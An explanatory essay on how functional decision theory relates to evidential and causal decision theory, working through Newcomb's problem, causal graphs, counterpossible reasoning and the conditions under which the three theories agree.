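# How functional decision theory relates to evidential and causal decision theory

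## Three ways to compute the value of an act

Evidential, causal and functional decision theory share the rule that an agent should maximize expected utility, but they differ on how to apply it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected utility when performing it is treated as evidence. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, is based on her decision function, which is the mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to acts that her deliberation computes. Under FDT, she should choose the output of that function that would have the best results wherever that output matters.

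The three theories favor the same act in most everyday choices, but they can favor different ones in Newcomb-like problems, where an act correlates with something valuable that it does not cause.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an online essay, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A dry walk is worth 10 to her without the umbrella and 8 with it, while a wet walk is worth −5 without it and 2 with it. If the chance of rain is 20%, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and the expected utility of carrying it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so she should leave it at home.

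Rain is equally likely whether or not the walker takes the umbrella, so the same probability applies to both acts. Often, though, the probability of an outcome depends on the act. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who would rather not study for an exam, although studying would raise her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has; failing is worth −2 and −8 respectively. The value of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The student concludes that she may as well go out, because not studying is better if she is going to pass and also better if she is going to fail, but this reasoning ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing.

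The probabilities therefore have to vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a convenient neutral notation for this, in which the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* if *a*) · U(*a*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The trouble is in the word "if". Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. That is some evidence that the coin favors heads, so heads on the next toss is now more probable. But the first toss has no influence on the second. How probable is heads on the second toss *if* the first lands heads? As a question about evidence it has one answer, and as a question about influence it has another.

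Ordinary language marks the difference by grammar. Schwarz's chapter uses the example of Nazi Germany's attempts to build a nuclear weapon. If the attempts *did* succeed in 1944, something must have prevented Hitler from using the weapon, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never used one. If the attempts *had* succeeded, Hitler would probably have used the weapon and might have won the war. Philosophers call the first kind of supposition indicative and the second subjunctive. In the first, we add the supposed fact to everything we believe and look for the best way to make it all fit. In the second, we keep the past as it was up to the relevant moment, change one thing, and work out what follows.

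The same distinction applies when an agent supposes something about her own act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a rational agent who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If we learned that she took the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she *were* to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply be poorer. Evidential theorists compute expected utility with the first kind of supposition. Causal and functional theorists use the second, but functional theorists apply it to the output of a function.

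### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that made this distinction famous. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The agent knows all of this and wants only the money, so dollars can stand for utility, here and in the problems that follow.

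| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential theorist asks how likely the box is to be full given that the agent takes one box, and then how likely given that she takes both. The predictor's record supplies the answers, 99% and 1%. So:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

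One-boxing has a much higher evidential value than two-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in one passage. This is a slip, since they use a probability of 0.99 there and give $990,000 when they run the same numbers for FDT.) With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A causal theorist starts from the fact that the choice has no effect on the box. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box is full. Whatever *p* is, it must be the same in both calculations:

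One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $1,000,000*p*

Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = $1,000,000*p* + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, and there is no need to know *p* to see it.

An agent who follows CDT, and knows that she does, will be nearly sure that she will take both boxes and that the predictor foresaw this, so *p* will be close to 0.01. Her causal values are then about $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The evidential calculation also gives $11,000 for two-boxing, but it gives $990,000 for one-boxing. If she were instead nearly sure that she would one-box, both calculations would give about $990,000 for one-boxing, but for two-boxing the evidential value would be $11,000 and the causal value $991,000. In both cases, the two calculations agree on the value of the act she expects to perform and disagree on the value of the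 other.

### Conditioning and intervening

The two calculations are easier to compare on a small graph with three nodes: the act A, the contents B of the opaque box, and the payoff V. Arrows run from A and B to V because the payoff depends on both. There is no causal arrow between A and B. The act comes too late to affect the box's contents, and the contents do not affect the act because the agent cannot see them. But A and B are correlated, so the graph needs some kind of link between them to represent the correlation.

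Conditioning means updating probabilities on the supposition that something is true, while keeping every correlation. When the agent conditions on one-boxing, her expectations about V change by two routes. She loses the $1,000 in the transparent box through the direct arrow from A to V. She gains a 99% chance of $1 million through the link from A to B, which leads on to V.

Intervention means setting a variable directly, so that only its downstream effects change. Before setting A, the agent cuts the links between A and its causes and correlates, which here means the link to B. Setting A then leaves the probability of B unchanged, so one-boxing only loses her $1,000.

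*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that a graph made only of causal arrows needs a fourth node to explain the link between the act and the prediction. This node is the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. It influences both the act and the prediction, and the prediction in turn influences the box. Conditioning on the act therefore gives information about the predisposition. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the act no longer carries information about anything earlier.

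In symbols, the evidential value of an act *a* is an ordinary conditional expectation, and the causal value uses an operator, written *do*, that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

Evidential: E[V | A = *a*] = Σ P(B = *b* | A = *a*) · V(*a*, *b*)

Causal: E[V | *do*(A = *a*)] = Σ P(B = *b* | *do*(A = *a*)) · V(*a*, *b*)

Both sums run over the two possible contents *b* of the box, and the payoffs V(*a*, *b*) are the four entries in the table above. The sums differ only in their probabilities. P(full | A = one-box) is 0.99 and P(full | A = two-box) is 0.01, whereas P(full | *do*(A = one-box)) and P(full | *do*(A = two-box)) are both *p*.

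Estimating the two quantities also requires different data. An experimenter can estimate the evidential one just by recording what similar agents choose and what they receive, as MacDermott and colleagues explain. For Newcomb's problem, the records would show that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. To estimate the causal one, the experimenter would run a randomized trial, assigning some agents to take one box and others to take both. The assignment would have to come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not foresee it and fill the boxes to match. Full boxes would then turn up about equally often in both groups, and the two-boxers would leave with about $1,000 more on average. Both findings would be correct answers to different questions, and the data cannot determine which question a deliberating agent ought to ask.

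The evidential calculation, unlike the causal one, is undefined for an act the agent is certain she won't perform. The conditional probability P(*b* | *a*) is the probability of *a* and *b* together divided by the probability of *a*, so it has no value when *a* has probability zero. An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes therefore has no evidential value for one-boxing to compare with that of two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing on Wolfgang Spohn, observe that such an agent will two-box whatever she knows about the predictor. To reach the usual evidential verdict, which is to one-box, she must start with at least a little doubt about what she will do.

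### Where the theories came from

The classic statement of the evidential view is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which uses no causal notions. Jeffrey left them out to keep the theory simple, and this does simplify it, because conditional probability has a one-line definition while philosophers still argue about what causation is. Jeffrey also presented a representation theorem showing that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she were maximizing expected utility by the evidential formula.

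Causal decision theory began with a 1972 letter to David Lewis, in which Robert Stalnaker suggested correcting the evidential formula by replacing the conditional probability of *s* given *a* with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain". In Newcomb's problem, the conditional "if I were to take one box, it would be full" is exactly as probable as the box's being full, so two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Gibbard and Harper developed this proposal in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted 1981) and distinguished two quantities that earlier writers had conflated. One measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and the other measures how effective the act would be in getting the agent what she wants. They held that the second is the genuine expected utility.

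In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), Lewis praised Jeffrey's theory as simple and elegant but said it recommended "an irrational policy of managing the news". His own version replaces the conditionals with dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. The agent divides her probability among these hypotheses. Two of them matter in Newcomb's problem, that the box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Weighting these by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the same sums as the causal calculation above, though the two formulations can diverge in special cases. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) supplied a representation theorem general enough to cover both evidential and causal decision theory. On Joyce's account, the two sides share a theory of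 value and disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts.

The vocabulary of graphs came from separate work on causal inference in statistics and computer science. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek (1994) argued that much of the debate was misplaced, because the disputes depend on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about.

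Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others developed the ideas behind functional decision theory largely outside universities, in exchanges on the internet forum LessWrong, although David Gauthier, Spohn and Christopher Meacham had published related proposals in academic philosophy. Yudkowsky and Soares first stated the theory in full in 2017, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) brought it into the *Journal of Philosophy*. A functional theorist asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that would differ if that output differed. In Newcomb's problem this includes the predictor's forecast, so she gets the same values as the evidential theorist, $990,000 and $11,000, but she calculates them by intervening on the output of her decision function.

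## Functional decision theory as causal reasoning about a decision function

Causal and functional agents both work out the value of an act by intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two quantities in nearly the same form:

Causal: E[V | *do*(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*]

Functional: E[V | *do*(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

V is the payoff, as before. ACT is what the agent physically does, and OBS is what she observes before choosing, which here is *x*. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a node for the output of her decision function when its inputs are her probabilities *P*, her graph of dependencies *G* and her observations *x*.

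In the causal formula, the agent sets the node for her physical act and conditions on what she has observed. In the functional formula, she sets the node for her decision function's output, and the observation is an input to that function, so it determines which node she sets. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses, so we can drop the observation *x* and compare only which node each agent sets.

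The agent's model can, without circularity, contain a node for the result of the calculation she is using the model to perform. She can have a node for a quantity without knowing its value, just as we can write "6288 + 1048" before adding it up. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

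### Newcomb's problem with a function node

The function node, F, is at the top of the graph. One arrow runs from F to the act node, ACT, because the agent does what her deliberation concludes. Another runs from F to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what her deliberation would conclude. The prediction also depends on whether the predictor gets this case right, which it does with probability 0.99. An arrow runs from the prediction to the opaque box, and both ACT and the box have arrows to V. The graph for an agent who follows causal decision theory has the same shape, with her predisposition in place of F, but she sets ACT rather than the top node.

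To evaluate one-boxing, the functional agent sets F to "one-box". No arrows lead into F, so she has nothing to cut. She then follows the arrows out of it. The act becomes one-boxing. The prediction becomes "one-box" if the predictor is accurate and "two-box" if it is not, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

To evaluate two-boxing, she sets F to "two-box" and follows the same arrows. The act becomes two-boxing, and the box is now full only if the predictor has made a mistake:

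0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These are exactly the evidential values. The act in this graph always matches the output of F, so learning the act amounts to learning the output. And because nothing in the graph lies upstream of F, setting F changes the same probabilities by the same amounts as learning its value would. In symbols,

E[V | ACT = *a*] = E[V | F = *a*] = E[V | *do*(F = *a*)].

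Both steps rely on features of this particular graph, and neither holds in general.

Functional decision theory still uses the causal theorist's method of setting a node, changing what lies downstream of it, and leaving everything else alone. This makes a practical difference when the agent is sure of what she will do. As we saw, an evidential agent who is certain that she will one-box cannot calculate an expected value for two-boxing, but a functional agent who is equally certain can set F to "two-box" and calculate an expected value of $11,000.

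The same point answers an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as common. A functional agent knows that she one-boxes, so she is 99% sure that the opaque box is full. Why doesn't she then take both boxes? A causal agent with the same beliefs would, because she keeps the 99% fixed when she considers each choice. But the functional agent is 99% sure of the million because her function outputs "one-box", so when she supposes a different output, she also supposes a different prediction. She doesn't need to believe that her choice sends a signal back in time to the predictor.

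### Subjunctive dependence

The arrow from F to the prediction represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of each depends subjunctively on that function. This differs from an ordinary causal arrow, which connects events, because the output of a mathematical function is not an event.

Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither influences the other. They agree because both are computing the same sum. Levinstein and Soares describe such systems as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons", and take this to hold in counterfactual scenarios as well as in the actual one. The link can be imperfect. A cosmic ray might hit one calculator's circuits, and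 a predictor's model of the agent might contain errors, which is why the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 99% of the time.

We would expect a calculator on Earth to agree with one built on the far side of the universe by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. These two calculators have no shared history that could be an ordinary common cause, so the history that calculators on Earth share doesn't seem necessary for their agreement.

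Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down whatever a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. A functional agent therefore has to consider only those correlations between her act and the world that hold because something depends on the output of her decision function.

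Yudkowsky and Soares also use the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens to contrast FDT with CDT. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter *a*. A causal agent intervenes on a token, her own act here and now, while a functional agent intervenes on the type, the conclusion of her reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place, including in the predictor's model of her.

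### One graph for all three theories

MacDermott and colleagues represent all three theories on the same graph. In a mechanised causal graph, as they call it, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the act, and another runs from the rule to the mechanism of the prediction, which has an arrow to the prediction. The act and the prediction determine the payoff. The rule replaces the "predisposition" node from the simpler graph.

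The evidential and causal formulas stay as they were. With RULE for the decision rule, the functional one becomes

E[V | *do*(RULE = *r*)].

Evidential and causal agents treat the rule as they treated the predisposition. An evidential agent treats her act as evidence about the rule, while a causal agent cuts the arrow from the rule to her act in the causal graph. A functional agent sets the rule itself, which affects the payoff through both her act and the prediction.

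MacDermott and colleagues depart slightly from the original formula by having the agent choose a whole rule, with an act for every possible observation. They say they do this for simplicity. In the formula of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent chooses only the output for the observation she has made. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the whole-rule version, but leave it out of their paper because they think it matters only in some problems with several agents.

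On this account, FDT is CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and the arrows in her causal graph stand for logical as well as physical causation. The second change makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has studied the agent and so her rule already physically influences the prediction. It does matter if she is playing a game against a copy of herself that runs on the same source code. Intervening on her rule could then mean two things. It could change the result of compiling the code only in her own case, which would leave the copy as it was, or it could change the result everywhere, which would change the copy too. MacDermott and colleagues treat only the change everywhere as an intervention on a logical variable, and an FDT agent needs this kind of intervention.

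They also point out that a functional agent faces an "epistemic problem". A randomized trial can measure causal values, and it could also assign decision rules to agents at random. But nobody can assign an output to a mathematical function, so we cannot yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent would learn what she needs to know.

### Supposing the impossible

A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's decision function outputs "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. When she sets F to "two-box", she is therefore supposing something that could not have been true, which philosophers call a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from counterpossibles, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

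Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory, FDT′, in which the agent asks a seemingly easier question, "What if I ran a different function?" Her actual function, *d*, searches through a list of other functions, estimates how well she would do if she ran each one, and copies the act of the best. Suppose a function on the list two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor forecast the output of *d*, which is not on the list. If she imagines running the new function but leaves the forecast unchanged, she breaks the link between forecast and act, as a causal agent does. To keep the link, she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* forecasts as if *d* behaved like the new function, which again requires her to say how the world would look if *d* had an output it doesn't have.

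Some philosophers question whether the agent has to suppose something impossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) asks why she shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem", which could be true or false. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops the idea by distinguishing two readings of "my decision function". The phrase can mean the particular function the agent actually has, or whichever function she has in the scenario under consideration. On the second reading, "my decision function outputs two-boxing" is contingent, because she might have had another function. Kocurek argues that this reading still gives functional decision theory's verdict in Newcomb's problem, and that it suits human beings better, since hardly any of us know what function we compute. Only an agent who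 is certain of her function, and stays certain whatever output she supposes, has to reason from a counterpossible. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might be in that position, and the theory's developers had such agents in mind from the start.

This seems right for predictors. If the agent had had a different function, a predictor who studied her would have studied an agent with that function and forecast accordingly. It is harder to say the same of copies, because a copy in another room might well have gone on running the old function. When MacDermott and colleagues intervene on the decision rule in a purely physical graph, they find this pattern. The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but refuses to cooperate with her copy in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Functional theorists want her to cooperate,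 so they can't rely on Kocurek's contingent reading alone. They also need some reason why the copy's function would change along with hers.

### The missing logical graph

The calculation for Newcomb's problem was easy because the story makes it obvious where the graph's arrows go. For the general case, Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario in which the sentence is true, but they don't know how to define one. Instead, they require the agent to start with a graph of logical dependencies, just as a causal agent starts with a causal graph. Pearl worked out how to derive causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and they don't settle whether Pearl's framework is suited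 to solving it. Soares and Fallenstein's earlier paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), presents one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs.

Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal, and much of his report concerns this gap. One of his worries is that mathematicians already suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows from the supposition. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent reasons this way, then from the supposition that her function two-boxes, she can conclude both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars.

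He also doubts that her revised probabilities would still be probabilities. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes the false output. Those axioms entail that the output is false, and a coherent probability function that gives the axioms probability 1 must give probability 1 to everything they entail. So she would have to be certain of the supposed output and certain of its negation. (This would also undercut the use that Yudkowsky and Soares make of Joyce's representation theorem, which assumes coherence.)

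Another difficulty arises when the function actually outputs *B* in one problem and *B′* in another. When the agent supposes that it outputs *A* in the first problem, it is unclear whether she may hold *B′* fixed in the second. If she may not, Schwarz observes, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. We can sensibly say that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false, without accepting every absurd claim about what else would be true of them. A functional agent can also do without a complete theory of impossible suppositions, because she only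 needs answers to fairly narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if her function had a different output. People seem able to answer those questions.

Soares goes further in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous reader hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A deterministic agent compares several acts but will perform only one of them. Soares thinks she has to imagine impossibilities when she deliberates, whichever theory she follows, and the only question is which ones. Schwarz denies that a causal agent has to do this. He says that when she considers one-boxing, she can imagine a scenario in which her decision function also outputs one-boxing, and that this scenario is not impossible.

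I think Schwarz has the stronger argument about what kind of impossibility is involved, because an act that conflicts with the actual past and the laws of nature is still not a contradiction in arithmetic.

 

His first two worries also look less serious when we return to the graph. In the Newcomb calculation, the agent changes one node and follows the arrows, without deriving anything from the sentence "F outputs two-box". Her probabilities for the act, the prediction and the box remain coherent. She runs into trouble when her model also contains the mathematical facts that fix the output of F, because she must then decide which of them to suspend, and she doesn't have a good logical graph that would settle that.

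Kocurek replies differently to the worry about coherence, arguing that an agent who supposes something impossible is in effect reinterpreting her own words. Within the supposition, she may be certain of a sentence she would write as "*A* and not *A*", but her "not" no longer means what ours does. Her credences can therefore still satisfy the probability axioms as stated in our language. To find out what would follow from an impossible supposition, she looks for interpretations that make it true and checks what else is true under them. Kocurek concedes that this leaves much open, because many interpretations are available and only context determines which are reasonable.

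### Proposals for building the graph

The most direct recent attempt to fill the gap is Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT*, posted on LessWrong on 13 March 2026. Hebbar starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others. "My algorithm one-boxes" causes "the predictor puts a million dollars in the box", but not the other way around. Hebbar proposes defining such causation by conditional independence, which statisticians also use to infer ordinary causal graphs from data. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are correlated, but once we know the function's output, the act carries no further information about the prediction, as we would expect if the function is a common cause of both.

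To apply this test, the agent needs probabilities for the relevant logical facts before she has worked them out. Once she is certain of her function's output, it no longer correlates with anything. Hebbar therefore suggests that she rewind her model of the world to a point before she knew the output. This might be made precise with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and refines them step by step as it computes, without being certain from the start of everything its known facts entail. The agent could go back to an earlier step, when both possible outputs of her function still had some probability.

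Another of Hebbar's suggestions does not require ignorance. It treats two logical facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less work than proving each separately. A proof that the agent's function one-boxes and a proof that an accurate simulation of it one-boxes would overlap almost entirely. Since people are often confident of mathematical claims without a proof, Hebbar would extend the measure from proofs to heuristic arguments. A commenter on the post objected that the measure could detect only positive dependence, because proving one fact never makes another harder to prove.

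Conditional independence doesn't always determine the graph either, as Hebbar acknowledges. If we reversed one arrow in Newcomb's problem, so that the act led to the function's output and the output led to the prediction, the act and the prediction would still be independent given the output, just as they are when the output leads to both. But setting the function node would now change the prediction but not the act. Hebbar expects realistic graphs to contain enough other variables to rule out the wrong arrows. For now, the agent in the post's procedure starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against the conditional independences, and revises it where they don't fit. Hebbar says that a proper formalization would have to do without the guess.

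## When the three expected utilities are equal

Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which the three theories agree, as they do in most everyday choices. The agent's act must cause every correlation between itself and the other variables in her graph. There is one permitted exception, the link between the act and the output of her decision function, since an act naturally correlates with the deliberation behind it. When the condition holds,

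E[V | ACT = *a*] = E[V | *do*(ACT = *a*)] = E[V | *do*(F = *a*)].

They don't spell out the derivation, but it takes only two steps.

### Deriving the equality

Let Z stand for everything in the graph, apart from F, that the act does not cause, such as the weather or the agent's genes. The payoff depends on the act and on Z, so the evidential value is

E[V | ACT = *a*] = Σ P(Z = *z* | ACT = *a*) · E[V | ACT = *a*, Z = *z*].

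The causal value is the same sum with P(Z = *z*) in place of P(Z = *z* | ACT = *a*), because setting the act does not change anything the act does not cause. If the condition holds, the act and Z are uncorrelated, so the two probabilities are the same and the two sums are equal. Conditioning on the act still gives the agent information about F, but this does not change the evidential value, because F affects the payoff only through the act. If F also affected the payoff through a prediction, the prediction would correlate with the act without being caused by it, and the condition would fail.

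Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the disagreement between EDT and CDT as one about which states may appear in a decision table. In EDT the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, and in CDT they must be causally independent of them. The values of Z are independent of the acts in both senses, so evidential and causal theorists can use the same table here.

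The second step shows that the causal and functional expected utilities are equal. When the agent sets F to *a*, the act becomes *a*. F affects the payoff only through the act, and setting F does not change Z, so setting F to *a* gives every outcome the same probability as setting the act to *a* directly.

### A choice with no predictor

Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, has a convenient example, with figures from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. An agent is deciding whether to smoke or quit. She believes that smoking causes cancer, and that 60% of people who smoke get it, compared with 20% of people who quit. A long life is worth 10 to her and a short one 0, and the joy of smoking adds 1 to either. Her evidential values are

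Smoking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quitting: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

If she sets the act instead of conditioning on it, as in causal decision theory, the arrow from smoking to cancer is still there, so she uses the same percentages and gets 5 and 8 again. If she sets the output of her decision function, as in functional decision theory, that output determines her act, and the same percentages apply. She should therefore quit under all three theories.

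Now suppose that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. This changes the causal graph but not the percentages for smokers and quitters, so the evidential values are still 5 and 8. A causal agent, though, assigns cancer the same probability *c* whether she smokes or quits. Smoking is worth 11 − 10*c* to her and quitting 10 − 10*c*, so she smokes. A functional agent also smokes, because cancer doesn't depend on what her function outputs.

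### An agent who is certain of her choice

The condition mentions both correlations and causes, and it matters which we check first. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that she will one-box. Her act does not vary under her probabilities, so it cannot correlate with the contents of the box. If we look only for correlations that the act does not cause, we find none, and the condition seems to hold.

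But as we saw earlier, the three theories assign different values to two-boxing for such an agent. The causal value is $991,000, the functional value is $11,000, and the evidential value is undefined.

We therefore have to read the condition off the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares already use the graph to determine which correlations the act causes, but we also have to use it to determine which variables are connected. If the agent has observed nothing relevant, the evidential and causal values are equal when every route by which the act and the payoff could be correlated leaves the act by an outgoing arrow. If F also leads to the payoff only through the act, the functional value matches them. In Newcomb's problem, one route runs backward from the act to F, then forward through the prediction to the box. This route exists no matter how sure the agent is of what she will do.

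The correlation disappears only at exact certainty. If she leaves a one-in-a-million chance of two-boxing, the probability that the box is full given that she two-boxes is still 1%, and the evidential value of two-boxing is still $11,000.

### Equal values and equal choices

Theories can recommend the same act without assigning it the same value. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right only 50.02% of the time. The evidential and functional values are both $500,200 for one-boxing and $500,800 for two-boxing. The causal value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, as it always is in this problem. All three theories recommend two-boxing, even though the three expected utilities are not all equal.

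The three expected utilities can also differ in a problem with no predictor. The second step of the derivation depends on the agent reliably doing what her function outputs. Suppose that smoking does cause cancer, but that 10% of the time the agent does the opposite of what she decided, by chance. Smoking still has an evidential and causal value of 5, and quitting still has a value of 8 on both theories. The functional value of the output "smoke" is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3, and that of "quit" is 7.7. She should still quit, but the three expected utilities are no longer exactly equal.

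Agreement about what to do is also cheap. If there are only two acts, and each theory recommends exactly one of them, then at least two of the three theories have to agree. Any pair can be the one that does:

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT | Theories that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | One-box | FDT and EDT |
| Smoking lesion problem | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke | FDT and CDT |
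| Transparent Newcomb problem, box full | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | EDT and CDT |

These are Yudkowsky and Soares's verdicts. The smoking lesion problem is like the story about the gene, but with a lesion instead of a gene. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. MacDermott and colleagues give the same verdicts for the two Newcomb problems. They also find that EDT and FDT recommend cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while CDT recommends defecting, which is the same split as in the original Newcomb problem.

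The table gives little reason to think that FDT is really a form of EDT, as the first row might suggest, or a form of CDT, as the second might, because at least two of the three theories had to agree in each row.

With three acts available, each theory can recommend a different one. Suppose an agent can press a red, a blue or a green button. A perfect predictor has already paid her $10 if it foresaw that she would press red. A gene makes people press blue, and everyone who has it, and nobody else, inherits $20. Pressing green pays $1. The evidential values of red, blue and green are $10, $20 and $1, so an evidential agent presses blue. A causal agent presses green, because her choice cannot affect the other sums. A functional agent holds the chance of the gene fixed but lets the prediction vary with her output, so she presses red, which is worth $10 more to her than blue and $9 more than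 green.

### Self-knowledge and screening off

The evidential and causal values can be equal even when there is a predictor, if the agent knows enough about herself. Conditioning on an act differs from setting it only because the act is evidence about its own causes, and an agent who already knows those causes learns nothing more about them from the act. The known causes screen off the act from the box, meaning that neither gives information about the other once the causes are given. (The tickle defense is a version of this argument that concerns the agent's desires.) The LessWrong post *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* goes further. It treats the statistical relationships in a causal diagram as the only part of causation that matters for decisions, and has the evidential agent condition on all the inputs to her act.

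The researcher Abram Demski turned the idea into a theorem. Demski's agent chooses a mixed strategy, which gives each act a probability, and a randomizer then picks the act. The graph has a node D for the strategy and an arrow from D to the act. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, a later post of Demski's, lists four assumptions behind the result:

1. Compatibility: the evidential and causal agents face the same graph, and its arrows fit its probabilities.
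2. Exploration: every act gets at least some small probability, so that the agent can condition on it.
3. Ratifiability: the agent knows which strategy she has chosen, and the strategy still looks best to her when she knows this.
4. Implementability: nothing except D has an arrow into the act.

Implementability implies that D screens off the act from everything the act does not cause, and ratifiability implies that the agent knows D. So when she conditions on an act, she learns only about its effects, which are also the only things that change when she sets the act. The evidential and causal values are therefore equal for every act, and the same strategies are stable under both theories.

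In Newcomb's problem, both agents end up two-boxing. Suppose a randomizer picks the agent's act according to her strategy, which must give each act a probability of at least 1%. The predictor forecasts the likelier act from her strategy with 99% accuracy, but it can't foresee what the randomizer will pick. If she knows that her strategy is to one-box with probability 99%, she is 99% sure that the opaque box is full, whichever act the randomizer picks. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, even by the evidential calculation, so she would rather two-box and her strategy isn't ratifiable. If she knows that her strategy is to two-box with probability 99%, the values are $10,000 and $11,000, and she has no reason to change it.

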